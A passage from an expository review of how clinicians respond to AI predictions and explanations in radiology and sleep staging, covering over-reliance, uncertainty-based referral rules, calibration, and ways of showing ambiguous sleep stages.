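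Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not mitigate this harm. If these figures held in a clinic, a model that gave biased predictions for more than about 28% of patients would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without it, because $4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) = 0.28$.

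An explanation exposes such a bias only if the clinician notices that the marked part of the image is irrelevant to the disease and then rejects the prediction instead of looking for another reason to believe it.

### Good explanations for bad advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) examined both the correctness of the AI's advice and the quality of its explanation. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays, aiming for people who were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right on 70% of the images.

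Participants judged 20 images in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. They believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same image classifier produced all the suggestions. The maps came from a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covered a large area of the X-ray. A model trained on explanations in real radiology reports generated the written explanations.

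Three radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. This is different from both faithfulness and plausibility, since a sentence can describe an X-ray accurately without describing how the model reached its prediction. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating and named the four possible combinations:

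| Explanation | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| More correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when cases were split by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. In the misleading cases, text made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text raised accuracy by 6.6 points compared with maps. Text therefore made participants more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, whether or not those suggestions were right.

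When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, participants with saliency maps were 4.9 points less accurate than those without explanations. When the two matched, maps combined with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 points over maps alone, which implies that maps alone raised it by about 1.8 points.

The net effect of an explanation therefore depends on $q$, the share of cases in which its quality matches the correctness of the advice. For maps alone, the expected change in accuracy is:

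$$1.8q - 4.9(1-q)$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above about 0.73. For map and text together, the loss in mismatched cases was 3.9 points, so the break-even value is about 0.38. In another passage, Kayser and colleagues give a smaller gain in matched cases, 4.3 points, which would raise the break-even value to 0.48. They selected images to cover the whole range of explanation quality evenly, so an ordinary clinic may have a different $q$.

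These estimates are uncertain. Some effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, although the gain from showing map and text together in matched cases remained significant. The general pattern is still plausible because the misleading cases resemble the earlier example, in which the map boxed a genuine spindle in an N3 epoch that the model labelled N2. If the model found the spindle but gave it too much weight, even a perfectly faithful map would mislead the clinician.

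A designer who followed participants' preferences would have made the wrong choice. On average, participants ranked text explanations highest and saliency maps lowest, even below having no explanation. They also estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, though the two were equally accurate.

### Language models and written reasons

Kayser and colleagues' model first predicted a label, then generated an explanation with that label as part of the input, so the explanation tended to support whatever the model had predicted. Large language models can present written reasons in other formats, and the format seems to matter.

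Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups for a radiology task. The control group worked without AI. The other three received a language model's advice as a standard answer, a differential diagnosis (a list of possible conditions) or a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning).

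Physicians performed best diagnostically and relied on the model more appropriately when it showed step-by-step reasoning, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the experiment. Those shown differential diagnoses were at greater risk of following incorrect suggestions, even though physicians are used to that format. Each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the experiment needs to be repeated with more people to check the ranking of formats.

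The result qualifies Kayser and colleagues' finding that text encourages over-reliance. A step-by-step explanation may give the reader several claims to check, and a single false one can raise doubt. But a sound written argument, like a plausible saliency map, may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

### How experience changes the use of explanations

Less experienced clinicians may benefit from explanations because the marks show them where to look. The non-radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study became more accurate with arrows, and the less experienced sleep technicians in Hwang and colleagues' study also seemed to gain, though the evidence was weak. If this is why they benefit, wrong marks should do harm, because a clinician who struggles to find the abnormality may not search beyond them. The loss from mismatched maps in Kayser and colleagues' study fits that prediction.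 Barnett and colleagues' results are less informative, since their readers may have gained mostly from seeing the predicted category.

Specialists may gain little from marks because they recognise the pattern without them. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a written diagnosis is enough to direct a radiologist to the right area. The neurosurgeons' negligible gain from SmoothGrad supports this account. However, the radiologists in the lung-lesion study gained 4.7 points from an AI with explanations, and those in Gaube and colleagues' study gained on the hardest case. Specialists may therefore gain more on difficult cases than on easy ones.

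*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung-cancer treatment, also found that both specialists and non-specialists improved. Ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted whether treatment would control each patient's disease, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and an explanation of how each factor contributed to it. The specialists' sensitivity rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and the other physicians' from 0.77 to 0.90. Because the physicians received the prediction and the explanation together, the study cannot show whether the specialists needed the explanation.

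Alternatively, specialists may use explanations mainly to judge the AI, because they can tell when a marked region is poor evidence. The drop in false alarms among the lung-lesion radiologists fits this account. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists detect errors by checking individual lesions. Their confidence in the AI fell when the explanation exposed a mistake. It did not let them evaluate the logic behind the overall classification, so it was better at revealing a wrongly marked lesion than a wrong conclusion from correctly marked ones.

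In the retinopathy study, retina specialists with AI assistance were more accurate than the model alone, so they must have corrected more errors than they introduced. This supports the idea that specialist knowledge helps, but the specialists could have found the model's errors by reading the image without the heatmap.

Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that non-specialists can also judge a map. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less correct maps as more useful. An incoherent map had apparently helped them notice that something was wrong.

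Clinicians may also pay less attention to the AI's reasons than this account requires. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compares the features that clinicians chose as reasons for a diagnosis with the features an AI gave. The measure of overlap is:

$$D = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If a clinician names three features, the AI names two, and they share one, the overlap is $2 \times 1/(3 + 2) = 0.4$. Among 871 images on which the clinician and the AI agreed about the diagnosis, the rank correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087. Clinicians trusted the AI almost as much when its reasons differed from theirs as when they matched. The analysis excluded cases where the diagnoses differed, and clinicians might examine the AI's reasons more carefully in those cases.

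It is unclear whether experience protects clinicians from wrong predictions. A biased model misled the practising hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, but they were not imaging specialists, and neither were the people Kayser and colleagues recruited. Gaube and colleagues included both specialists and non-specialists but gave neither group wrong advice. A direct test would give specialists and non-specialists both right and wrong predictions, each with and without an explanation.

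*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* presents a method that could help show whether specialists ignore the marks or look at them and dismiss them. The researchers tracked physicians' eye movements during assessments of six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. The AI's treatment advice was safe in some cases and unsafe in others. In a pilot, doctors' judgements matched the intended safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. A similar study of sleep scoring would need epochs in which the AI's errors were equally clear.

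### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI

Answering before seeing the AI's advice made the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. This does not always improve accuracy. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time and acceptance falls by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong suggestions, accuracy changes by $-7 + 3 = -4$ points.

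Comparing a clinician's judgement before and after seeing the AI's output shows what the AI changed. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed ten skin lesions, chose a management plan and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's assessment, which was sometimes wrong, and decided whether to change their answers. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* uses a similar design with 50 physicians and a simulated patient with chest pain. A clinic could use such records to count how often the AI led clinicians to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer.

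Clinicians who record their own judgement first can still benefit from AI output. In the lung-cancer study, physicians' accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65 after they saw the AI's output, although specificity fell slightly. The study had no group that saw the AI's output from the start, so it cannot show whether answering first reduced over-reliance.

The main drawback is the extra time. In Kraft and colleagues' study, a manual first pass roughly doubled the time for scoring arousals. A sleep clinic could limit the extra time by asking for a first judgement on only a random tenth of epochs. If that came to 96 epochs, it would take 12 minutes at 7.5 seconds each. This would be enough to monitor how scorers respond to the AI over many nights, but it would not protect the other 90% of labels.

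### Prompting a second look

Software could also ask clinicians to reconsider a label they have just accepted. This may be worth trying because participants in Kayser and colleagues' study spent no more time on cases with poor explanations than on cases with good ones.

Prompting a scorer to check labels again improves them only if the scorer corrects more labels than they spoil. Suppose a scorer has accepted 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, and is prompted to recheck them all. If the scorer corrects 30% of the wrong labels and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones, they fix six labels and spoil four. At 7.5 seconds per label, the scorer spends 12.5 minutes to gain two correct labels. If the scorer instead mistakenly changes 10% of the right labels, they spoil eight, and the recording ends up with two more wrong labels than before.

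A prompt would be more useful if it directed the scorer to evidence that could disprove the label. If the model labels an epoch N3 in a recording with sweat artifact, the software could show a prompt to compare the marked delta waves with the signal from another electrode. Repeating "Are you sure?" throughout an overnight recording would probably teach scorers to dismiss the question without checking.

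Kayser and colleagues gave some participants both a map and text, which let them compare the two, although the study did not test prompts. The combination reduced over-reliance compared with text alone and took almost the same time per case (43.1 seconds versus 42.8). It still took about 20% longer than the prediction without any explanation (36.0 seconds).

### Training on the AI's mistakes

The sleep technician described earlier discovered a recurring error during the test and learned to distrust N3 labels in recordings affected by sweat. Scorers could learn about such errors in training, before they use the software. The training would need to include wrong predictions with convincing explanations, because scorers who saw only obviously misplaced saliency maps would learn only the easy part of the task.

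Gaube and colleagues compared their participants with physicians in an earlier experiment that used the same X-rays but included incorrect advice. On cases with correct advice and no arrows, the earlier group rated AI advice at 4.96 out of 7, compared with 5.28 in the later group. The two groups rated human advice almost identically. Seeing errors seems to have lowered the earlier group's opinion of the AI, yet these physicians still often failed to reject its wrong advice. The two groups took part two years apart, so other differences may have contributed to the lower rating.

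Training could also make clinicians reject good advice. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* summarises earlier research in which trust fell quickly after an automated system made errors and was hard to restore even when its performance stabilised. Trainers should therefore mix right and wrong predictions, tell clinicians after each one whether it was right, and measure how often they accept wrong predictions and reject right ones.

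*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes an experiment on a related form of preparation. Radiologists assessing lung nodules received either an informative or a reflective introduction to the AI, and saw its output either with or without explanations. The researchers expected explanations to make radiologists use the AI's recommendations more often. More frequent use would be a poor measure of successful training, because it also increases when radiologists follow more wrong recommendations.

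Training adds less work to each case than a prompt or a first judgement because it happens before routine work begins. But the clinic has to collect examples from its own patients, have several experts confirm which predictions are wrong, and replace the examples when a new version of the model makes different mistakes.

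## Flagging ambiguous cases and showing the case for another label

Training on known mistakes prepares a scorer for recurring errors, but an epoch that could be either of two stages may not resemble any of them. A saliency map for the predicted stage can also look the same whether the model gave the second most likely stage a much lower probability or nearly the same one. Software can use the model's probabilities to measure how uncertain each prediction is and send the most uncertain epochs to a scorer, who then needs to see the evidence for each likely stage.

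### Measuring doubt

Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, measured doubt with Shannon entropy:

$$S(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for stage $i$, and a stage with zero probability adds nothing. Entropy is 0 bits when one stage has all the probability, and $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits when all five stages are equally likely. Dividing by 2.32 gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

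Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. A scorer may care more about how close the top two stages are, which the margin measures directly:

$$U_M = 1 - (p_{\text{highest}} - p_{\text{second}})$$

The two measures can rank epochs differently, as these made-up examples show.

| Probabilities (Wake, N1, N2, N3, REM) | Entropy in bits | Normalised entropy | Margin measure |
|---|---|---|---|
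| 0.46, 0.48, 0.04, 0, 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.93, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.44, 0.56, 0, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 0.06, 0.07, 0.75, 0.06, 0.06 | 1.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Both measures distinguish the near tie between Wake and N1 in the top row from the clear N2 in the second. But the bottom row is almost as uncertain as the near tie when measured by entropy, even though N2 leads by 68 percentage points. Entropy is lower for the third row, where the choice is between Wake and N1, than for either of those rows.

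Rusanen and colleagues compared five such measures on recordings from 56 people with sleep apnea. They removed the most uncertain epochs according to each measure and checked how well the model's labels for the remaining epochs matched the majority of five scorers. When they removed less than 10% of epochs, the measures did about equally well. Between 10% and 75%, entropy did somewhat worse than the others, perhaps partly because of epochs like the one in the bottom row.

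### What a referral rule costs

A referral rule decides which epochs a person must check. At 7.5 seconds each, checking all 960 epochs of an eight-hour night takes 120 minutes. Checking only the most uncertain 20%, or 192 epochs, takes 24 minutes. The 24-minute estimate is optimistic, because a scorer who jumps to an isolated epoch has to look at its neighbours too. If that adds five seconds each time, the review takes 40 minutes.

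Checking only the most uncertain epochs saves time but misses some errors. Rusanen and colleagues' model matched the majority on 82% of epochs in the apnea recordings, which would leave about 173 mismatches in a 960-epoch night. The most uncertain 40% of epochs contained over 80% of the mismatches with every uncertainty measure except entropy. A scorer who checked that 40% would spend 48 minutes on 384 epochs, find about 138 of the mismatches, and miss the other 35.

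A rule can refer a fixed share of each night's epochs to the scorer, or every epoch above a fixed threshold. A fixed share makes the workload predictable, but the scorer then reviews correct labels in an easy recording and misses doubtful ones in a hard recording. A threshold adapts the number of referrals to the patient. Kang and colleagues' threshold flagged 18% of one healthy sleeper's night and 81% of the night of a patient with severe apnea, so the rule saved hardly any work on the second recording.

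### One technician and 20 nights

Kang and colleagues flagged every epoch with an entropy above 1 bit, the value for an even split between two stages. This rule misses epochs where only two stages have any probability, because their entropy can't exceed 1 bit. It would not flag the third epoch in the table above.

The model staged sleep from a single EEG channel. A registered technician then scored the flagged epochs in 20 test recordings, ten from healthy people and ten from people with sleep apnea. The technician could see all the signals but not the model's labels or the original manual ones. The table gives the average kappa with the original manual scoring, calculated from the published figures for each night.

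| Source of the labels for flagged epochs | All 20 nights | Healthy | Sleep apnea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Technician | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Technician, clinically relevant confusions only | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Copied from the original manual scoring | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Kang and colleagues report in their abstract that the method improved kappa by 0.28 on average. This figure is the difference between the top and bottom rows, so it assumes a reviewer who always reproduces the reference label. With the real technician, kappa did not improve on average. It rose on eleven nights, fell on seven and stayed the same on two.

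The largest drop, from 0.55 to 0.15, was on the night when 81% of epochs were flagged. After review, most of that night's labels were the technician's, so the 0.15 mainly measures how much two human scorers disagreed about a patient with severe apnea. It doesn't show which scorer was right. Copying the reference labels into that night's flagged epochs gives 0.95, but only because about four in five labels are then copies of the reference they are compared with.

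Limiting the review to clinically relevant confusions did help. Kang and colleagues give the example of an epoch that could be REM or N3, as opposed to one that could be Wake or N1. If they used the reference labels to select these epochs, a clinic could not repeat the selection because it would not have those labels. Software could instead select epochs by the model's two most likely stages.

The claimed 60% saving in time is also indirect, because 60% is the average share of epochs that the software left unflagged. The technician needed 27 minutes per night to review the flagged epochs, but the paper gives no timed review of whole nights for comparison. The published counts of flagged epochs are also too unreliable for calculating the time per epoch. They add up to 5,781, exactly the number of epochs that the model got wrong, and one count would imply a recording of nearly 15 hours. That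 column probably lists errors by mistake, so the figures here are based on the percentages.

Kang and colleagues also suggest a rule that needs no reviewer, in which the software switches each uncertain epoch to the model's second choice. Judging by their results, the rule would not suit every sleep stage. When the model was uncertain and chose N2, the label was right 70% of the time, and switching would have replaced those correct labels with wrong ones.

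### Does the model doubt what scorers dispute?

Rusanen and colleagues call their model aSAGA, for automatic sleep analysis with grey areas. The grey areas are the epochs that it marks for another look. To find out whether these are also the epochs on which people disagree, they used the 50 home recordings that ten scorers had labelled. The share of scorers who chose a stage served as that stage's human probability, and they applied the same formula to the scorers and the model:

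$$U_U = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i^2$$

For the scorers, this is the chance that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, would differ. An epoch counted as a grey area if the value was above 0.6.

By that standard, a median of 2.4% of epochs per recording were grey areas for the scorers and 10.3% for the model. The model flagged 61% of the human grey areas that at least one scorer had marked as uncertain, and 54% of the rest. At those median rates, it would flag about 99 epochs in a 960-epoch night, including roughly 13 of the 23 that the scorers disputed.

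The threshold makes the human figure surprisingly low. If ten scorers split five to five between Wake and N1, the formula gives 0.5, and the epoch doesn't count as a grey area. A split of four, four and two gives 0.64 and does count. Grey areas in this test therefore always involve at least three stages, which excludes the troublesome two-way disputes at the borders of N1 and N3. The near tie in the first table scores 0.56, so it wouldn't count either. The results show that the model's uncertainty overlaps with severe human disagreement, but not how well the model finds ordinary close cases.

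One result does support a software flag. Some human grey areas fell on epochs that none of the ten scorers had marked as uncertain, so the disagreement showed only when their labels were compared. A scorer working alone can't make that comparison, and the model could partly make up for this.

The flag doesn't show where the doubt comes from. aSAGA runs on each EEG and EOG channel separately and averages the probabilities. If one channel gives Wake 0.9 and N1 0.1 and another gives the reverse, the average is an even split, the same as if both channels were evenly split. Disagreement between channels might come from a loose electrode, while an even split in both suggests a borderline signal. Rusanen and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may lose this information. Showing each channel's probabilities would preserve it.

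This was a retrospective test, and no scorer reviewed the model's flags.

### Simulated review with U-Sleep

In 2024, researchers tried a more elaborate measure of uncertainty on U-Sleep, a sleep-staging network trained on 19,578 recordings and then tuned on a hospital's own data. They added a second network that learned to predict the probability U-Sleep gave to the reference stage, which is the one the physician chose. If U-Sleep gives N2 a probability of 0.7 and N1 0.2, and the physician chose N1, the second network's target is 0.2. The second network also uses the epochs before and after, so it can learn that labels near a change of stage are less reliable.

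Given a wrong label and a right one, the second network assigned lower confidence to the wrong one 85.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% when U-Sleep's highest probability was used as the confidence score. These figures come from recordings scored by more than 50 physicians. The second network's advantage was much smaller on two other sets, each scored by one senior physician.

In a simulated review, raising kappa from about 0.76 to 0.90 required checking 25.6% of epochs in the mixed set and between 19% and 29% in the other two sets. At 7.5 seconds per epoch, a physician would need about 31 minutes to review 25.6% of a 960-epoch night. The software replaced every wrong label below the confidence threshold with the label already on file, which assumes that a physician would correct every error in the reviewed epochs. The bottom row of Kang and colleagues' results relies on the same assumption,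 but their technician's labels were far less accurate than it requires.

A physician rescoring their own recordings might come closer, because the reference would at least reflect their own habits. But scorers often change their labels when they repeat their work, probably most often on epochs where a model's predictions are uncertain. A simulated review is useful for comparing measures of uncertainty, but measuring how much the labels improve requires a live review.

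### Errors made with confidence

No referral rule flags the model's confident errors. In Kang and colleagues' recordings, 35% of the N3 labels below the entropy threshold did not match the reference label, which was nearly always N2 in these cases. The mismatch rate was 40% for confident N1 labels and 27% for confident REM labels. These errors were partly due to the use of a single EEG channel, which left the model without the eye movement and muscle tone data that help identify REM. Better models will make fewer confident errors, but the rule will still not flag the ones they make.

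Correctly classified N1 epochs had a higher mean entropy (1.32 bits) than incorrectly classified ones (1.11 bits), so a reviewer who followed the entropy flag for N1 would have spent more time on correct labels.

A flag and a saliency map can both fail on sweat artifact. If the drift leads a network to give N3 a probability of 0.97, the entropy is low, so the epoch isn't referred to the scorer. If the scorer opens it anyway, the map supports the wrong label. The technician in Hwang and colleagues' study learned to distrust such labels by seeing several of them, but might not see any under a rule that refers only flagged epochs.

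A clinic can estimate how often unflagged labels are wrong by adding a random sample of unflagged epochs to each review. If the rule flags 20% of the night, 768 epochs remain, and a 5% sample is 38 epochs, or just under five minutes of review. One night's sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but samples from a hundred nights would give a good one. They would also give separate estimates for patients with apnea or Parkinson's disease if enough of these patients are included.

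### Calibration between patient groups

A threshold works as intended only if a given probability means the same thing for every patient. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the epochs to which it assigns a 0.7 probability of N1 should be N1 in the reference.

A model can lose calibration without changing any of its labels. Suppose N1 leads Wake by 1.0 in a network's scores and the other stages are negligible. Softmax gives N1 a probability of 0.73, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. If another network produces scores twice as large, the lead is 2.0, the probability is 0.88 and the entropy is 0.53 bits. Both networks predict N1, but a threshold of 0.7 bits would flag only the first network's prediction.

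Changes in patients or equipment can shift the probabilities in a similar way. Rusanen and colleagues trained their network on standard sleep-laboratory signals and then applied it to recordings from forehead electrodes that people attached at home. They suggest that this mismatch may explain why the model had four times as many grey areas as the scorers. If so, some flags reflected unfamiliar equipment much more than ambiguous sleep. They propose calibrating the model for each type of recording or letting technologists adjust the threshold. Letting technologists adjust it needs care, because a busy technologist can raise the threshold to shorten the review.

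A shift towards unfamiliar patients is more dangerous when the model stays confident, because the review workload then doesn't rise to alert clinicians. AJMC's *Challenges in Implementing AI in Sleep Medicine Draw Focus at Sleep Conference* (2026) lists this kind of shift and uncertain reference labels among the obstacles to validating sleep AI. It adds that models trained in high-income settings may perform worse in places with fewer resources. Clinics there should set their own threshold for flagging cases instead of using the one supplied with the software.

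Calibration also depends on whose labels the model is compared with. If the labels come from one physician, a probability of 0.7 for N1 should mean that this physician would choose N1 on 70% of such epochs. It could instead mean that seven physicians on a panel of ten would choose N1, if the panel provides the labels. A model calibrated to a strict scorer will look badly calibrated when compared with a lenient one, even for the same patient.

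### Arguments for conflicting labels

A scorer who sees a flag knows to check the epoch but not what to look for. A contrastive map could mark the part of the epoch that separates the two leading stages, but neither a number nor a mark shows which scoring rule is at issue.

*Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (Schaekermann, 2020) tested two versions of an AI assistant with experts. Both the conventional and the ambiguity-aware version suggested labels for medical recordings and showed a numerical estimate of uncertainty. The ambiguity-aware version also highlighted cases likely to divide experts and presented arguments for the conflicting labels.

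The experts reviewed a significantly larger proportion of contentious cases with the ambiguity-aware assistant. Since both versions displayed uncertainty estimates, the increase must come from the highlighting, the arguments or both. This suggests that people respond less to a number beside a label than to a clear statement that colleagues would disagree.

The experiment also varied how relevant the arguments were. Experts selected some from the scoring guidelines to fit the case, and others were chosen at random from the same guidelines. Relevance affected how accurately participants revised the suggested labels, so a tool can't simply attach a stock rule to each stage. For an epoch between Wake and N1, a useful pair of arguments would give the measured duration of alpha for Wake and the duration of the flatter EEG for N1. A reminder that sawtooth waves support REM wouldn't help the scorer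 choose between them.

The assistant was a simulation built from real experts' discussions, so it had better information about which cases were contentious, and why, than a working model would have for a new patient. The experts' behaviour was real, but the result shows what a good ambiguity-aware assistant might achieve once built. Reviewing more contentious cases is only an intermediate goal. The extra time is worthwhile if it leads to better labels, or at least a record that the label was in doubt.

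The experts' discussions could also be used as training data. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that stores the reasons experts give for their sleep stages in a form software can process. A model could learn from these records which reasons usually accompany a dispute. Schaekermann's dissertation, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2020), reports a controlled experiment with ten medical generalists. Reading specialists' deliberations improved their understanding of difficult patient cases and their diagnostic accuracy. Those deliberations were the specialists' own words about the same cases, and generated arguments are unlikely to be as good.

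Showing alternatives can also backfire, as differential diagnoses did in Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment. A second label may reassure the reader that the software has covered every possibility, even if both labels are wrong. A scorer should still be able to choose a stage the assistant did not show.

### Reasons from the written rules

Software can also generate arguments by applying the manual step by step. *Staging by the Book* (Hardarson, Popov and colleagues, 2026) encodes the AASM rules in a program. The program first detects spindles, slow waves, alpha rhythm and other features. It then checks each epoch against the rules for N3, Wake, REM, N2 and N1, in that order, and stops at the first rule the epoch satisfies. A second pass uses neighbouring epochs to label any that remain unlabelled.

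The program logs each check. For an epoch labelled N2, an entry might show that slow waves filled 15% of it, below the 20% needed for N3. This tells the scorer why the program rejected N3 and by how much. A figure of 19% would be close enough to the threshold to justify a careful count. GPT-4, a large language model, then turns the log into a readable explanation.

The program stops at the first match, so the log covers only the stages it tried before the final one. For example, it immediately labels an epoch with 21% slow waves as N3 and never evaluates the case for N2. Running every check on every epoch and recording how far each rule was from being satisfied would fix this with little extra work.

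A larger problem is that the program's labels often disagree with those of human scorers. On 49 home recordings, it matched the majority of ten scorers on 60.5% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.42. It correctly identified 83.5% of N2 epochs and 68.7% of REM epochs, but recall was low for Wake and N1, the pair of stages for which a scorer would most want arguments. Kappa was 0.61 on the one recording that Hardarson and colleagues used to develop the rules.

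A reviewer examined 20 epochs from that development recording to find the source of the errors. Most of the disagreements came from missing or inaccurate feature detections, and the rules were usually sound. This result is tentative because the sample was small and came from the recording used to develop the program. If it holds, a logical explanation would often rest on a wave that isn't there, and the scorer could discover this only by looking at the EEG.

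Hardarson and colleagues see the program as a companion for auditing deep-learning models, but flagging every epoch where the program and a model disagree would produce far too many flags. On the same set of recordings, aSAGA matched the majority on 83% of epochs, after Rusanen and colleagues had excluded those that scorers marked as uncertain. If one system is right on 83% of epochs and the other on 60.5%, they must disagree on at least 22.5%, and probably on many more. It would be more practical to use the model's probabilities to choose which epochs to flag, and the rule checks to explain what separates the two most likely stages.

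### When one label misdescribes the epoch

Some epochs still have two defensible labels after a clinician has reviewed the flag, the map and the arguments. Forcing the clinician to choose one produces a clean hypnogram, but the figures that a physician reads no longer show the doubt. A hypnodensity graph instead shows the probability of every sleep stage in every epoch. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* treats these probabilities as the main output and derives the single label from them.

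Whether the doubt matters depends on the clinical question. For example, choosing between Wake and N1 changes total sleep time, but choosing between N1 and N2 does not, because both are sleep stages. Kang and colleagues suggest showing the two most likely stages and letting the clinician decide whether the ambiguity needs to be resolved. They note that distinguishing sleep from wakefulness may be enough to diagnose sleep apnea, but diagnosing narcolepsy requires reliably identifying sleep onset and REM.

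An unresolved dispute over labels can affect a diagnosis. Suppose a patient has 31 breathing events and 60 epochs that could be Wake or N1, and that none of the events falls in those epochs. If all 60 are Wake, the patient slept for 6 hours and has 5.2 events per hour. If all 60 are N1, the patient slept for 6.5 hours and has 4.8. The usual cut-off for mild sleep apnea is 5. Reporting only one of these rates would hide that the diagnosis depends on how 30 minutes of ambiguous EEG are labeled.

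Software can carry the probabilities through to the total instead of rounding each epoch to one stage:

$$\text{expected sleep time} = 0.5 \text{ minutes} \times \sum_t \left(1 - p_t^{\text{Wake}}\right)$$

The near tie from the first table, with a Wake probability of 0.46, would add 16 seconds of sleep instead of 0 or 30. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the model's calibration. The physician also needs the range, because an expected value of exactly 5 events per hour would look more precise than it is.

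The ambiguity may itself be clinically informative. In myScience's *How these sleep scientists are embracing uncertainty*, the sleep researcher Overeem argues that a conventional hypnogram can look normal in a patient who wakes unrested, while a hypnodensity graph might reveal unstable sleep. Testing this hypothesis requires separating unstable sleep from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of information. A probability of 0.5 for N1 can mean that the epoch contains 15 seconds of N1, that the whole epoch looks halfway between two stages, or that a loose electrode left the network with little usable signal. A scorer can often distinguish these cases by looking at the recording, so a useful report would include the scorer's reason for the doubt alongside the probability.
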